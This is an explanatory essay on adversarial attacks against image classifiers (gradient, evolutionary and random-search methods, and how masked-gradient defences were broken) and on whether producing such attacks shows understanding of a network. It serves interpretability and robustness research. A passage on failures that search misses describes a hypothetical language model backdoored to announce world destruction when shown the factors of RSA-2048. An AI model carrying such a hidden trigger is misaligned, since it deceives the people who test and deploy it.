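# Whether producing adversarial examples shows understanding of a neural network

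## Adversarial examples and how search finds them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has constructed to make a neural network give a wrong output, often by slightly changing an input the network handles correctly. In the best-known cases, someone adjusts the pixels of a photograph by amounts too small to notice, and a classifier that had labelled the picture correctly now labels it an ostrich. Engineers use such inputs to measure how reliable networks are and to train more reliable ones. Some researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how networks arrive at their outputs, hold that a person who understands how a network works should be able to construct inputs that make it fail. One objection is that computer searches construct such inputs in bulk with no account of how the network works. The strength of this objection depends on what the searches do.

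An image classifier is a function from pixels to scores. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, each image has 28 × 28 = 784 grey values between 0 and 1. The network processes these values in layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights and adds the results, with simple nonlinear steps between layers. The network outputs one score for each class, and its answer is the class with the highest score. Another function, the loss, condenses the scores into a single number that is low when the correct class scores well. Training adjusts the weights until the average loss over many labelled images is small. The weights then stay fixed, and every attack described below changes only the pixels.

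In the usual formal definition, an attacker starts with an image $x$, its correct label $y$, and a limit $\varepsilon$. An adversarial example is any valid image $\hat{x}$ for which the highest-scoring class is not $y$ and no pixel differs from its original value by more than $\varepsilon$ ($\|\hat{x}-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$). Other definitions limit the length of the change (the $\ell_2$ norm) or the number of pixels changed.

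In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named these inputs adversarial examples. For a given image, they looked for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label, and approximated it with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation method. They found an adversarial example for every image they tried, on every network they studied. On MNIST, changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%, while random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left accuracy at 51%, even though it made the digits hardly readable. The failures therefore lie in particular directions that random noise rarely hits. Examples built for one MNIST classifier also caused errors on others, at rates from 2% to 87%.

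### Following the gradient

L-BFGS was too expensive to run at scale. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The attacker runs the image through the network and computes the loss $J$ for the correct label. A backward pass (backpropagation, the same procedure that training uses) then gives the derivative of that loss with respect to each pixel: how fast the loss would rise if this pixel grew brighter. The attacker throws away the size of each derivative, keeps its sign, and moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of the sign:

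$$\hat{x} = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights. Close to $x$ the loss is roughly linear, so a change $\eta$ raises it by about $\nabla_x J \cdot \eta$. If each pixel may move by at most $\varepsilon$, that sum is largest when every pixel moves the full distance in the direction that raises the loss, so only the sign of each gradient component matters.

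A calculation with hypothetical numbers shows why this works so much better than noise. Suppose a classifier separates 3s from 7s with one linear score over 784 pixels, $s = w \cdot x + b$, and a positive score means 7. Every weight is either +0.05 or −0.05, and an image of a 7 has a score of 2. The derivative of the score with respect to a pixel is that pixel's weight, so the attacker can reduce the score by lowering pixels with positive weights and raising pixels with negative weights. If each pixel changes by 0.1 (ignoring pixels that are already fully black or white), each change moves the score in the same direction, down by 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. Together they lower the score by 784 × 0.005 = 3.92, from 2 to −1.92, and the label changes from 7 to 3.

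If a coin toss decides the direction of each pixel's change, the individual contributions are as large as before, but most of them cancel. Their sum has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of √784 × 0.005 = 0.14. A random shift large enough to exceed the margin of 2 would be more than 14 standard deviations from the mean, which practically never happens. The worst-case shift is √784 = 28 times as large as the typical random one, and this ratio grows with the size of the image. For a colour picture of 227 × 227 pixels, which has 154,587 values, the ratio is about 393.

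Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a real linear classifier (logistic regression) that separated MNIST 3s from 7s with 1.6% error. FGSM with $\varepsilon = 0.25$ raised the error to 99%. For a linear model, the method finds exactly the most damaging change that the limit permits. They hypothesized that deep networks, though nonlinear, behave linearly enough for the same method to work, and the results supported this. At the same $\varepsilon$, a maxout network (a multi-layer design then in common use) misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. An $\varepsilon$ of 0.25 is a large change for a photograph, but MNIST pixels are close to pure black or white, and people can still read the digits easily. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they changed the answer of a network called GoogLeNet with $\varepsilon = 0.007$, the size of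 the smallest step in an 8-bit image.

FGSM came from an idea about why networks fail, but people can run it without holding that idea. The program uses the image, its correct label, the limit on pixel changes and one gradient. Computing the gradient requires the network's weights, because backpropagation multiplies by them, but the result is one number per pixel. The program has no variable for what a layer or unit contributes, or for what the picture shows.

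A single step relies on a linear approximation that holds only near the original image. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) instead took many small steps, recomputing the gradient each time and clipping every pixel back to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. They compared the two methods on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with the Inception v3 network. The single step roughly halved accuracy even at the smallest $\varepsilon$ they tried, but larger steps reduced it little further until they began to destroy the image's content. The repeated steps found finer changes and produced more errors for $\varepsilon$ below 48 on the 0–255 scale. Neither method guarantees an error on any particular image.

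Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the repeated step into the form that researchers now call projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker starts from a random point within the permitted range around the image, then applies

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

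where $\alpha$ is the step size, $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of permitted changes and $\Pi$ moves any point that has strayed outside back to the nearest permitted one. Often the attacker runs the whole procedure from several random starts and keeps the worst result.

The loss of a deep network has many local maxima, and Mądry and colleagues tested whether PGD gets stuck at poor ones by starting it from 100,000 random points around individual images. The end points were far apart, at angles of nearly 90° to each other, but their losses were almost equal. So an image has a great many adversarial versions with about the same loss, and it hardly matters which one the search reaches. They conjectured that no other method restricted to gradients would find versions with much higher loss.

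They also used PGD in training, continually attacking the training images and teaching the network the correct labels for the altered versions. FGSM at $\varepsilon = 0.3$ reduced the accuracy of their ordinary MNIST network from 99.2% to 6.4%. The network trained on attacked images scored 98.8% on clean digits and 89.3% under 100 steps of PGD with 20 restarts. Adversarial training was less effective on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, where accuracy fell from 87.3% on clean images to 45.8% under a 20-step attack that changed pixels by at most 8 on the 0–255 scale.

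PGD is more powerful than FGSM but stores no more information. Between steps, it keeps only the current image and discards even the gradient it just used.

### Searching without the gradient

Black-box search also works without the gradient. It only queries the network, submitting an image and reading the scores, and keeps the changes that move the output toward a wrong answer. The attacker doesn't need access to the weights.

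In an early example, *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) evolved images from scratch, rather than altering photographs, until a network assigned them to a class with near certainty. The algorithm stores the highest-scoring image found so far for each class. In every round it picks one of these images at random, mutates it and runs the result through the network. If the new image scores higher for some class than the image stored for that class, it replaces the stored image. On MNIST, the algorithm took fewer than 50 generations to produce images that the network classified as each of the ten digits with at least 99.99% confidence, though people see only static in them.

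ImageNet was harder. Mutating individual pixels for 20,000 generations gave a median confidence of only 21.59% across the 1,000 classes, although 45 classes reached 99%. The researchers then evolved small formulas that compute a colour from a pixel's coordinates, which favours symmetry and repetition. After 5,000 generations the median confidence was 88.11%. Many of these pictures show some feature of their class once one knows the label, such as red stitching on white for a baseball. When the researchers erased some of the repeated elements, confidence often fell a little. They took this as a sign that the network relies more on local features than on an object's overall structure. This interpretation came from the researchers, as the algorithm stored only the best image found for each class and its score.

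Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, started from real images and allowed a single pixel to change by any amount. Each candidate attack consists of five numbers, two for the pixel's coordinates and three for its colour. The search method, differential evolution, begins with 400 random candidates. In each generation it builds 400 new ones by combining existing candidates arithmetically, and a new candidate replaces its parent if it moves the network's probabilities further in the wrong direction. The search runs for at most 100 generations, or about 40,000 queries. On three CIFAR-10 networks, finding an adversarial image took 12,400 to 20,000 queries on average.

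The headline success rates of 64% to 73% come from a version of CIFAR-10 on the competition site Kaggle that contains blurred, clipped and otherwise damaged images, and Su and colleagues included images that the networks already got wrong. They also ran nine searches for each image, one towards every wrong class, and counted the image as a success if any search succeeded. On the original CIFAR-10 test set, with correctly classified images only, the rates were much lower. A follow-up analysis, *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019), likewise counted only images that the network had originally classified correctly.

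| Network | One evolved pixel, Kaggle images | One random pixel, Kaggle images | One evolved pixel, original CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-convolutional | 68.71% | 49.70% | 22.60% |
| Network in Network | 72.85% | 41.72% | 35.20% |
| VGG16 | 63.53% | 15.57% | 31.40% |

Picking pixels and colours at random (the middle column) already worked on almost half of the images for one network. The paper gives the budget for this comparison both as 100 tries per image and as 80,000 evaluations, so the exact advantage of evolutionary search is hard to judge. On ImageNet, where a single pixel is a far smaller share of the picture, the attack succeeded on 16.04% of 150 test images against AlexNet.

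Goodfellow and colleagues had explained adversarial examples as the effect of many tiny changes adding up. Su and colleagues concluded that this explanation may not be necessary, since changing a single pixel can be enough. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the successful pixels changed by about half of the full colour range on average, while the tiny changes are invisible. The search did not depend on whether the explanation is right. Each candidate is a position and a colour, and the program does not record why one position works and its neighbour does not.

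*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019), the simplest and most effective of these black-box methods, uses random search, a technique that dates from 1963. It first adds vertical stripes one pixel wide to the image, randomly raising or lowering each colour channel in each stripe by the maximum permitted amount. It then repeatedly picks a random square and changes the perturbation inside it, again to one of the two extremes. It keeps the change if this reduces the margin between the correct class and the highest-scoring other class, and otherwise undoes it. The squares get smaller on a fixed schedule as the search goes on.

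With a limit of 10,000 queries per image and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, Square Attack failed on 0.3% of the images for Inception v3 and on 0.0% for two other ImageNet networks, ResNet-50 and VGG-16. The average number of queries was 197 for Inception v3, 73 for ResNet-50 and 31 for VGG-16. The median for VGG-16 was one, so the opening stripes alone were enough for at least half of the images.

Square Attack uses some knowledge about networks that its designers supplied. Convolutional networks slide small square filters across the image, and Andriushchenko and colleagues proved that a square patch covers more complete filter positions than any other shape of the same area. They chose the stripes because they had found such networks especially sensitive to them. This knowledge applies to a whole family of networks and includes nothing specific to the one under attack. To measure how much it helped,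 the team replaced the squares with scattered pixels, the stripes with uniform random noise, and the uniform colour shifts with independent ones. The average number of queries on ResNet-50 rose about fivefold, from 73 to 393, but the failure rate stayed at 0.0%.

Attacks that don't use gradients can work better than those that do. Some networks have gradients that are close to zero or point in unhelpful directions, so gradient attacks fail even though adversarial examples exist. Researchers call this gradient masking. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked an MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist pixel-wise changes, but limited the overall length of the change instead. At a radius of 2.5, PGD with 100 restarts reduced the network's accuracy to 36.0%, while a single run of Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced it to 2.4%.

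### Attacks on image classifiers in 2025 and 2026

All of these methods are now several years old, and the later ones are routinely used, largely because of gradient masking. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) recounts that many proposed defences hid the gradient without removing the adversarial examples, and stronger attacks then broke them. Croce and Hein (2020) responded in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks: two self-adjusting versions of PGD, another gradient attack called FAB, and Square Attack. An image counts as safe only if all four fail on it. Croce and Hein combined different methods because individual attacks fail badly on some classifiers, but in their tests at least one always worked well.

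*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026) describes AutoAttack as still the standard tool of RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for image classifiers built to resist adversarial examples. PGD is also still widely used on its own, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) calls it the standard benchmark attack.

Classifiers have become more resistant to adversarial examples but remain vulnerable. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested a range of RobustBench models on 1,000 ImageNet images, with changes limited to 4/255, or about 1.6% of the brightness range. An image transformer from 2024 classified 79.1% of the clean images correctly, 55.6% after PGD and 53.1% after AutoAttack. An older model of the same architecture fell from 75.3% to 38.8% under attack. Developers had designed both networks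 to resist attacks, but small, invisible changes still eliminated a third to a half of their correct answers.

These figures are best read as upper bounds, since a better search might find failures that AutoAttack misses. The survey *Auto-ART* (2026) reports one attack that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models by correcting for losses in which one term's gradient dominates the others. It also cites a benchmark of 16 models under nine types of attack, in which accuracy against the worst attack fell below random guessing, which suggests that resistance to one type of attack carries over poorly to others. Researchers have also begun to test the attacks themselves. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) uses AttackBench, a framework that limits every gradient attack to the same number of forward and backward passes and compares its result with the smallest perturbation that any of the competing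 attacks has found. It uses the best known result because the true minimum is generally infeasible to compute for a deep network.

### Claims about the inside of a network

Researchers who study how a network works want a mechanism claim, which is a statement about which internal parts of a network compute a behaviour, and how. None of these programs produces one. For the invented digit scorer above, the claim is that the score is a weighted sum, in which ink on a pixel with a positive weight counts towards a 7. For a deep network, the claim usually names a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that supposedly carries out a particular behaviour. For instance, a researcher might claim that two units in the second layer respond to closed loops and that their connections to the output raise the score for an 8. Deciding what counts as a component takes some care. Szegedy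 and colleagues found that the images that most strongly activated a single unit had visible features in common, but so did the images that most strongly activated a random combination of units. Researchers often support claims about circuits by running the network on data and recording or altering its internal values. They can instead read a claim from the network's parameters without running the network on data, which makes it a weight-derived claim. This is easy in the linear scorer, because the weights are the gradient, and their signs show which pixels to raise and which to lower for every image. With several nonlinear layers, the gradient differs from one image to the next, so researchers can't read a single list of signs off the weights.

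## The criterion and the argument against it

Interpretability researchers became interested in adversarial examples because they had trouble checking their explanations. Someone who claims that a certain unit detects dogs has no known correct answer to compare the claim with, since nobody designed the unit. In *Toward Transparent AI* (2022), Räuker, Ho and colleagues surveyed more than 300 works, mostly on the insides of neural networks, and complained that researchers too often treat a hypothesis as a conclusion.

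Their survey ranks ways of evaluating an interpretability tool by how demanding they are. The least demanding is to look at an image synthesised to excite a unit and say that it looks like a dog. A somewhat better test is to predict that the unit responds more reliably to images with dogs than to images without them, and then check. Räuker and colleagues wanted researchers to go further and show that an explanation helps an engineer do something useful with the network, such as designing new adversarial examples, editing the network by hand to change its behaviour predictably, or reverse-engineering a system. They wrote that using an interpretability tool to design adversarial examples is a way to "rigorously demonstrate the usefulness" of the tool.

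Stephen Casper, one of the survey's four authors, turned this into three tests in 2023. An interpretability tool should help people make novel predictions about how a network handles unusual inputs, control the network by guiding edits to it, or replace it with something simpler that does the same job. The first test includes designing adversarial examples and discovering trojans, which are flaws that someone plants in a network to be set off by a particular trigger. Casper argued that the three tests cover every option, because a person can only work with a network's inputs, work on the network itself, or get rid of it.

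Casper's reason for the list was that intuition is a poor judge of explanations. A unit can respond to dogs more than to anything else and still compute something more complicated than "dog". Researchers who rely on intuition will also favour mechanisms that are easy to grasp, and will tend to present their best cases. There is plenty of evidence for this worry. Räuker and colleagues pointed to plausible explanations that fail simple sanity checks. Three years later, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reported that researchers still commonly mistake hypotheses for conclusions. It cited convincing interpretations that later proved false, and cases where different methods gave different interpretations of the same phenomenon.

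Adversarial examples seem to avoid this problem, because anyone can check one by running the network, however persuasive the explanation behind it is. Sharkey and colleagues list handcrafted adversarial examples among the ways to validate an explanation. They define understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. In an interview with the AI safety podcast host Daniel Filan, Casper said that if you understand a network well enough to exploit it, you understand it very well. His claim is hard to dispute, but it assumes that the exploit came from understanding, and an observer who sees only the exploit still has to find out whether it did.

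### The objection, step by step

The objection uses two words in a narrow sense. Insight is possession of a true mechanism claim that supports correct conclusions about inputs and changes that nobody has tested yet. To certify insight is to give evidence that would be unlikely if the insight were absent. The argument then runs:

1. A result certifies insight only if it would be unlikely without insight.
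2. Search reliably produces adversarial examples without insight.
3. Therefore, producing adversarial examples does not certify insight.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them. It is also fairly modest, since it allows that many people who construct adversarial examples have insight and that this insight may help them. It applies to what might be called the bare criterion, on which success alone is enough to show understanding, whatever the network or method.

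### Tests that could have gone badly

The premise about unlikely results is a special case of a general view of evidence that the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo calls severe testing. According to Mayo (2024), we have evidence for a claim only to the extent that it has passed a test that would probably have exposed a flaw if there was one. She calls this probability the severity of the test. If nobody has done anything that could have exposed a flaw, there is no evidence for the claim, even if it is true.

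Suppose we test whether a researcher has insight into ResNet-50 by asking them to make it misclassify a photograph. Square Attack, a program that changes random squares of an image and keeps the changes that help, does this for practically every image. Someone with no idea how ResNet-50 works can download the program and pass. People without insight would hardly ever fail this test, so passing it is almost no evidence of insight.

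Asking for *novel* predictions, as Casper does, doesn't solve this by itself. Mayo (1996), in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge*, pointed out that novelty is neither necessary nor sufficient for a test to be severe. Adversarial examples are a clear case of novelty without severity, since nobody has seen the altered image before but a program can produce thousands more like it.

### How much a success should change an observer's mind

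A calculation with invented numbers shows how strongly the result depends on what search can do. Suppose an observer initially gives a probability of 0.20 that a researcher has insight into a network ($I$). The researcher then succeeds at constructing an adversarial example ($S$). By Bayes' theorem, the observer's new probability is

$$P(I \mid S) = \frac{P(S \mid I)\,P(I)}{P(S \mid I)\,P(I) + P(S \mid \text{not } I)\,P(\text{not } I)}$$

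Take a task on which people with insight succeed 95% of the time and people without it, using search, succeed 90% of the time. The probability becomes

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.20}{0.95 \times 0.20 + 0.90 \times 0.80} = \frac{0.19}{0.91} \approx 0.21$$

so the observer has learned next to nothing. Now take a harder task, on which people with insight succeed only 60% of the time but people without it succeed 5% of the time:

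$$\frac{0.60 \times 0.20}{0.60 \times 0.20 + 0.05 \times 0.80} = \frac{0.12}{0.16} = 0.75$$

Success on the harder task is far better evidence of insight, even though people with insight do worse on it than on the easy one. This is because they are about 12 times as likely as people without insight to succeed on the hard task, but only about 1.06 times as likely to succeed on the easy one.

Repeated success on the easy task adds evidence slowly. If each attempt were independent, ten successes in a row would raise the probability from 0.20 to 0.30, and it would take 46 to reach the 0.75 that a single success on the hard task gives. Real attempts are not independent, because a search that works on one photograph will probably work on the next. A thousand adversarial examples from the same program may therefore provide little more evidence than one.

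Severe testing gives the same ranking. If the test has only two outcomes, its severity is the probability that a person without insight would have failed, which is 0.10 on the easy task and 0.95 on the hard one. Some philosophers deny that severity should matter once the results are in. Mayo (2025) recounts that they appeal to the Likelihood Principle, which holds that the evidence in a result depends only on how probable each hypothesis makes that result, so outcomes that didn't occur are irrelevant. The dispute makes little difference here, because both sides need to know how often people succeed without insight, and both would consider a test weak if nearly everyone without insight could pass it.

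The two approaches still address different questions. Mayo (2019), in *Severe Testing*, distinguishes claims that have been well tested from claims that are highly probable. If the observer's initial probability had been 0.01 instead of 0.20, success on the hard task would raise it only to about 0.11, although the test would be just as severe. Certifying, as defined above, concerns the strength of the test and doesn't require anyone to be confident in the result.

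### Whether a gradient counts as knowledge of the network

The claim that search works without insight looks weakest for gradient attacks. Backpropagation multiplies by every relevant weight in the network, so one could say that projected gradient descent (PGD) uses information from more of the network than any human interpreter does. If the gradient is itself knowledge of how the network works, then a gradient attack is not an example of success without insight.

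This is correct for the linear digit scorer described earlier. Its gradient is its list of weights, and anyone who has those and the constant term can calculate the score of any image. A deep network's gradient at an image describes the network's behavior only near that image. It gives true information about the network, including how it treats untested images very close to the original, but it does not identify any internal part or show what would happen if someone removed a layer.

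Räuker and colleagues describe a similar limit on methods that use gradients to explain what individual units do. They write that these methods are only as valid as the local linear approximation behind them and cannot directly provide causal explanations. Counting the gradient as insight would also make the word too broad to distinguish people who understand a network from people who don't. Deep-learning software computes the gradient on request for any network trained in the usual way, so everyone with the software would have insight into all of those networks. Even if the gradient did count as insight, black-box search produces adversarial examples without access to it.

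Casper has defended a weaker position. In the interview with Filan, he suggested that a person who constructs an adversarial example has in a sense already interpreted the network. He said that saying a certain class of inputs fools the network is something like an interpretation, though perhaps not a rich or mechanistic one. This seems right. Someone who learns that one-pixel-wide stripes often fool convolutional networks knows a regularity they can apply to new images. But they can't say which part of the network the stripes disturb, so they have no basis for predicting what would happen if an engineer changed that part. If "understanding" includes knowing such regularities, search provides some of it, and the objection has to be about mechanistic understanding specifically.

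### Failures that search does not find

Automated search doesn't always find adversarial examples. Even against AutoAttack's four attacks, one robust image transformer still classified about half of its test images correctly. Some of those images may have adversarial versions that the attacks missed. If a researcher could construct one by reasoning about the transformer's circuits, critics would have to argue for their usual reply that a program would have found it anyway.

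Casper gave Filan an extreme example, which he credited to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. In it, a language model behaves normally unless its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a published number that is extremely hard to factor, in which case it outputs a statement that it will destroy the world. There may be only one input that causes this, and a search that can only submit inputs and read outputs has practically no chance of finding it, because it would have to factor the number. Casper argued that someone who examined the model's internals would have a much better chance of discovering the problem, for instance by finding a unit that recognises the factors.

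The example is hypothetical, but it shows that the objection depends on the task. Search works reliably on ordinary image classifiers, where adversarial examples lie close to almost every image, but not where failures are rare and nothing in the output shows that the search is getting closer to one. Under the bare criterion, a failure that any program could find counts as much as one that no known program could find.

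### Defences that attackers had to diagnose

There is also evidence that some attacks took analysis. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences against adversarial examples from papers accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers argued, without proof, that their defences held up even against an attacker with full access to the network. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients, Athalye and colleagues' term for gradient masking that results from a defence's design. Their attacks got past six of the seven completely and the other partially.

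One of these defences, thermometer encoding, converts each pixel's brightness into a row of ones and zeros before passing it to the classifier. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. A slightly brighter pixel usually gives the same row, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere and gives an ordinary gradient attack no direction in which to change the image. The defence's designers had built an attack for these encoded inputs, and the network still classified 50% of the images correctly under it.

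Athalye and colleagues ran each image forward through the real encoding, which is a series of steps, but replaced it with a smooth ramp on the backward pass. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack takes more iterations, but the gradient still points in a useful direction. This technique, which they call Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, reduced accuracy to 0%. If a defence cleans up the image and its output is close to its input, the attacker can use an even simpler substitution and treat the cleaning step on the backward pass as if it did nothing.

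Other defences use randomness. One randomly resizes and pads each image before classifying it. A gradient computed for one version may be useless for the next, and the designers had judged an attack covering more of the random choices to be computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over randomly drawn versions and found single altered images that fooled the classifier ten times out of ten.

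| Defence | Why ordinary gradients failed | What the attackers did | Accuracy the designers reported under attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (CIFAR-10) | Brightness enters in steps | Substituted a smooth ramp on the backward pass | 50% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding (ImageNet) | Each run sees a different version | Averaged the gradient over random versions | 32.8% | 0.0% |
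| PixelDefend (CIFAR-10), which repairs the image with a generative model | The repair process is too long to differentiate through | Substituted an approximate derivative for the repair | 46% | 9% |

These cases count against the claim that search always works without insight. The designers had tried gradient attacks on their own defences, and the attacks had largely failed. Athalye and colleagues succeeded because they had worked out which component blocked the gradient and how. Their claim about thermometer encoding fits the definition of insight because it is true of a part of the system and supported a correct conclusion about a change the designers had not tried. They concluded that gradient attacks would work again if they replaced the encoding on the backward pass.

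This insight is narrow, though. Engineers had designed the encoding and described it in a paper, so Athalye and colleagues could learn what it did by reading. They didn't need to know how the trained layers behind it classify images, and their success is no evidence that they did. Once they had a usable gradient, they could find adversarial examples with an ordinary search. Even that insight was unnecessary against one of the seven methods, a detector that judges an image by its distance from its neighbours. An attacker unaware of the detector could get past it with high-confidence adversarial examples built for the original classifier.

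How much a successful attack reveals about the attacker's understanding also changes over time. Athalye and colleagues published a list of symptoms of obfuscated gradients, for example that a single large step does better than many small ones, or that black-box search does better than a gradient attack. Anyone can check for these by running attacks, without looking inside the network. In 2018, breaking a defence that hides its gradients was good evidence that the attacker had diagnosed the problem. Researchers now routinely run AutoAttack, which includes a gradient-free search, so the same success may be evidence only that the attacker ran a standard tool.

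### Judging the image or the way someone made it

Suppose two researchers submit the same altered photograph, and the network misclassifies it. One ran Square Attack overnight. The other studied a circuit in the network, concluded that a certain texture would mislead the network, and painted that texture in. The photograph and the network's answer are the same in both cases, so they can't show which researcher used which method. A criterion that counts only the adversarial example must therefore treat the two researchers alike.

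Mayo explains in *Insevere Tests of Severe Testing (iv)* (2022) that to assess how severe a test was, one has to consider how the method would behave in general, including with outcomes other than the one that occurred. Here, that means asking what each researcher would have submitted if the network had worked differently. Square Attack would have found some other image that fooled the changed network. The researcher with the circuit would have painted in the same texture and failed, unless they had discovered the difference by studying the changed network. Only the second method, then, could have revealed a false belief about the mechanism.

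The people who proposed the criterion cared about how the adversarial examples were produced. Räuker and colleagues wrote about examples that someone designs *with an interpretability tool*, and Casper wanted to measure how competitive such tools are. The objection is therefore strongest against the simplified version, in which making a network fail is proof enough. Against the original version, it raises the question of how much the tool contributed. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which took up the proposal from Räuker and colleagues, concedes that its examples could have been found without the circuit that inspired them. Sharkey and colleagues treat competitive performance in fair comparisons with relevant alternatives as a higher standard than usefulness.

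An explanation can help someone produce an adversarial example and still be false. Suppose someone believes that the linear digit scorer contains a detector for the horizontal bar at the top of a 7. They erase the bar, and the network answers 3. The belief led them to the failure, but the scorer has no bar detector. It adds up weighted pixels, and some of the pixels in the bar had positive weights. Erasing other ink with the same total weight would have worked equally well. The false belief was useful, which may be enough for an engineer who wants to find failures. But this means an interpretation can meet Casper's standard, on which interpretations are good to the extent that they are useful, without showing that the person understands the network. To find out whether they do, someone has to test a case where the bar detector and the weighted sum lead to different predictions.

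### When an expected failure does not occur

The objection is only that success is weak evidence for insight. A failed attempt can be much more informative. On the easy task in the calculation above, people with insight fail 5% of the time and people without it fail 10% of the time. If the researcher fails, the observer's probability of insight falls from 0.20 to 0.11, whereas success would have raised it only to 0.21.

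The effect is clearer for a claim about a specific mechanism. Suppose a researcher claims that a digit classifier recognises an 8 by its two closed loops, and that nothing else in the image matters much. Then closing the upper part of a 6 should change the classification to 8. If the network still classifies the altered image as a 6, that is evidence against the claim. If it classifies the image as an 8, the result fits the claim, but it also fits many others, such as the claim that the classifier adds up ink in the upper right of the image.

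One failed test rarely refutes a claim. The loop may have been too faint, or other parts of the network may have outweighed the loop detectors on this image. Sharkey and colleagues say the researcher should then improve either the hypothesis or the way of dividing the network into components. The more specific the claim, the more a failed test counts against it. In *Insevere Tests of Severe Testing (iv)*, Mayo notes that hypotheses can pass poor tests because they contain vague terms. For example, almost no drawing would refute the claim that "loops play a role in recognising an 8".

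Adversarial examples from a blind search can also refute a claim about a network. Evolutionary search found images of static that an MNIST network classified as digits with near certainty. If someone had claimed that the network gives such confidence only to images with recognisable strokes, those images would refute the claim, even though the search program used no hypothesis about strokes. One counterexample is enough to refute a claim about what a network does on *every* input, and search is an easy way to look for one. Athalye and colleagues describe the same asymmetry for defences, where an attacker needs only one way around the defence but the defender must show that no attack can succeed.

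It matters which inputs the claim covers. Räuker and colleagues warn that an interpretation is valid only for the kind of data on which researchers have tested it. If the claim about strokes was meant only for scanned handwriting, a picture of static doesn't refute it. But a claim that narrow gives no reason to expect anything in particular on other images, so it lacks one of the advantages that were supposed to set interpretability apart from ordinary test sets.

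### Understanding a network that does not fail

The bare criterion also goes wrong in the other direction, because people can understand a network and be unable to make it fail. For example, suppose a network receives two inputs, $a$ and $b$, each 0 or 1, and computes $\max(0,\, a + b - 1)$. It should output 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise, and it does so for all four possible input pairs. Anyone who can read the formula understands the network completely, but there is no adversarial example for them to produce.

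Larger networks can have this property as well. Sharkey and colleagues describe how researchers compile simple programs into the weights of a network, so that the network implements them exactly. Researchers use these networks to test interpretability tools because they already know the correct explanation. If the program is correct on every permitted input, so is the network, and the program's author can explain every step. Some defences for image classifiers also come with a proof that no change to an image within a stated limit will alter the classifier's answer. Athalye and colleagues left two of these defences out of their study. If such a proof covers an image, neither insight nor search can produce a change within the limit that makes the classifier fail.

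In the RSA-2048 example, the network fails on some input, but understanding the network isn't enough to find that input. An engineer might find the unit that recognises the factors, trace its connections to the output and describe exactly what triggers the failure. To write the input down, the engineer would still have to factor the number, and understanding the network doesn't help with that.

A defender of the criterion can reply that it was meant only for networks that have adversarial examples within the allowed limit, but often we don't know whether a network has any, and insight can help us find out. With the linear digit scorer, changing every pixel by 0.1 was enough to turn a 7 with a score of 2 into a 3. If each pixel may change by only 0.05, the score can fall by at most 784 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 1.96, so it stays at 0.04 or above and the answer remains 7. Someone who knows the weights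 can work this out by hand. A search that found nothing within the smaller limit would leave open whether a better search might succeed.

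## Predicting the failure before looking for it

If two researchers submit the same altered photograph, it is easier to compare how well they understand the network when each has to write down what it will get wrong before anyone runs it. The prediction covers a family of inputs, such as all sentences built to a certain pattern, and states the wrong output and the share of the family on which the network will produce it. It also includes a control, a second family that matches the first except for the feature that supposedly causes the failure. Errors should stay rare on the control.

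A prediction that leaves out any of these details is easier to get right by luck. Without a rate, a researcher can claim success after one failure in a thousand. Without a control, the inputs may fail for a reason unrelated to the claimed mechanism, such as being unusually long. Search alone doesn't produce such predictions. Before the first query, someone using Square Attack can predict only that stripes often fool convolutional networks.

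### Predicting and accommodating

A researcher can also work in the other order, running the network and collecting its failures before looking for a mechanism that would explain them. Philosophers of science call this accommodation, and they have argued since the nineteenth century over whether predicting a result supports a theory more than accommodating it does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), William Whewell held that a theory cannot correctly predict a surprising result by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes were good for impressing "the ignorant vulgar".

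Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, trace the difference to overfitting. Real data contain accidents. If someone adjusts a theory until it matches every observation, it will probably match the accidents too, and those won't recur. Their argument builds on the Akaike information criterion, which estimates how well a model $M$ will predict new data:

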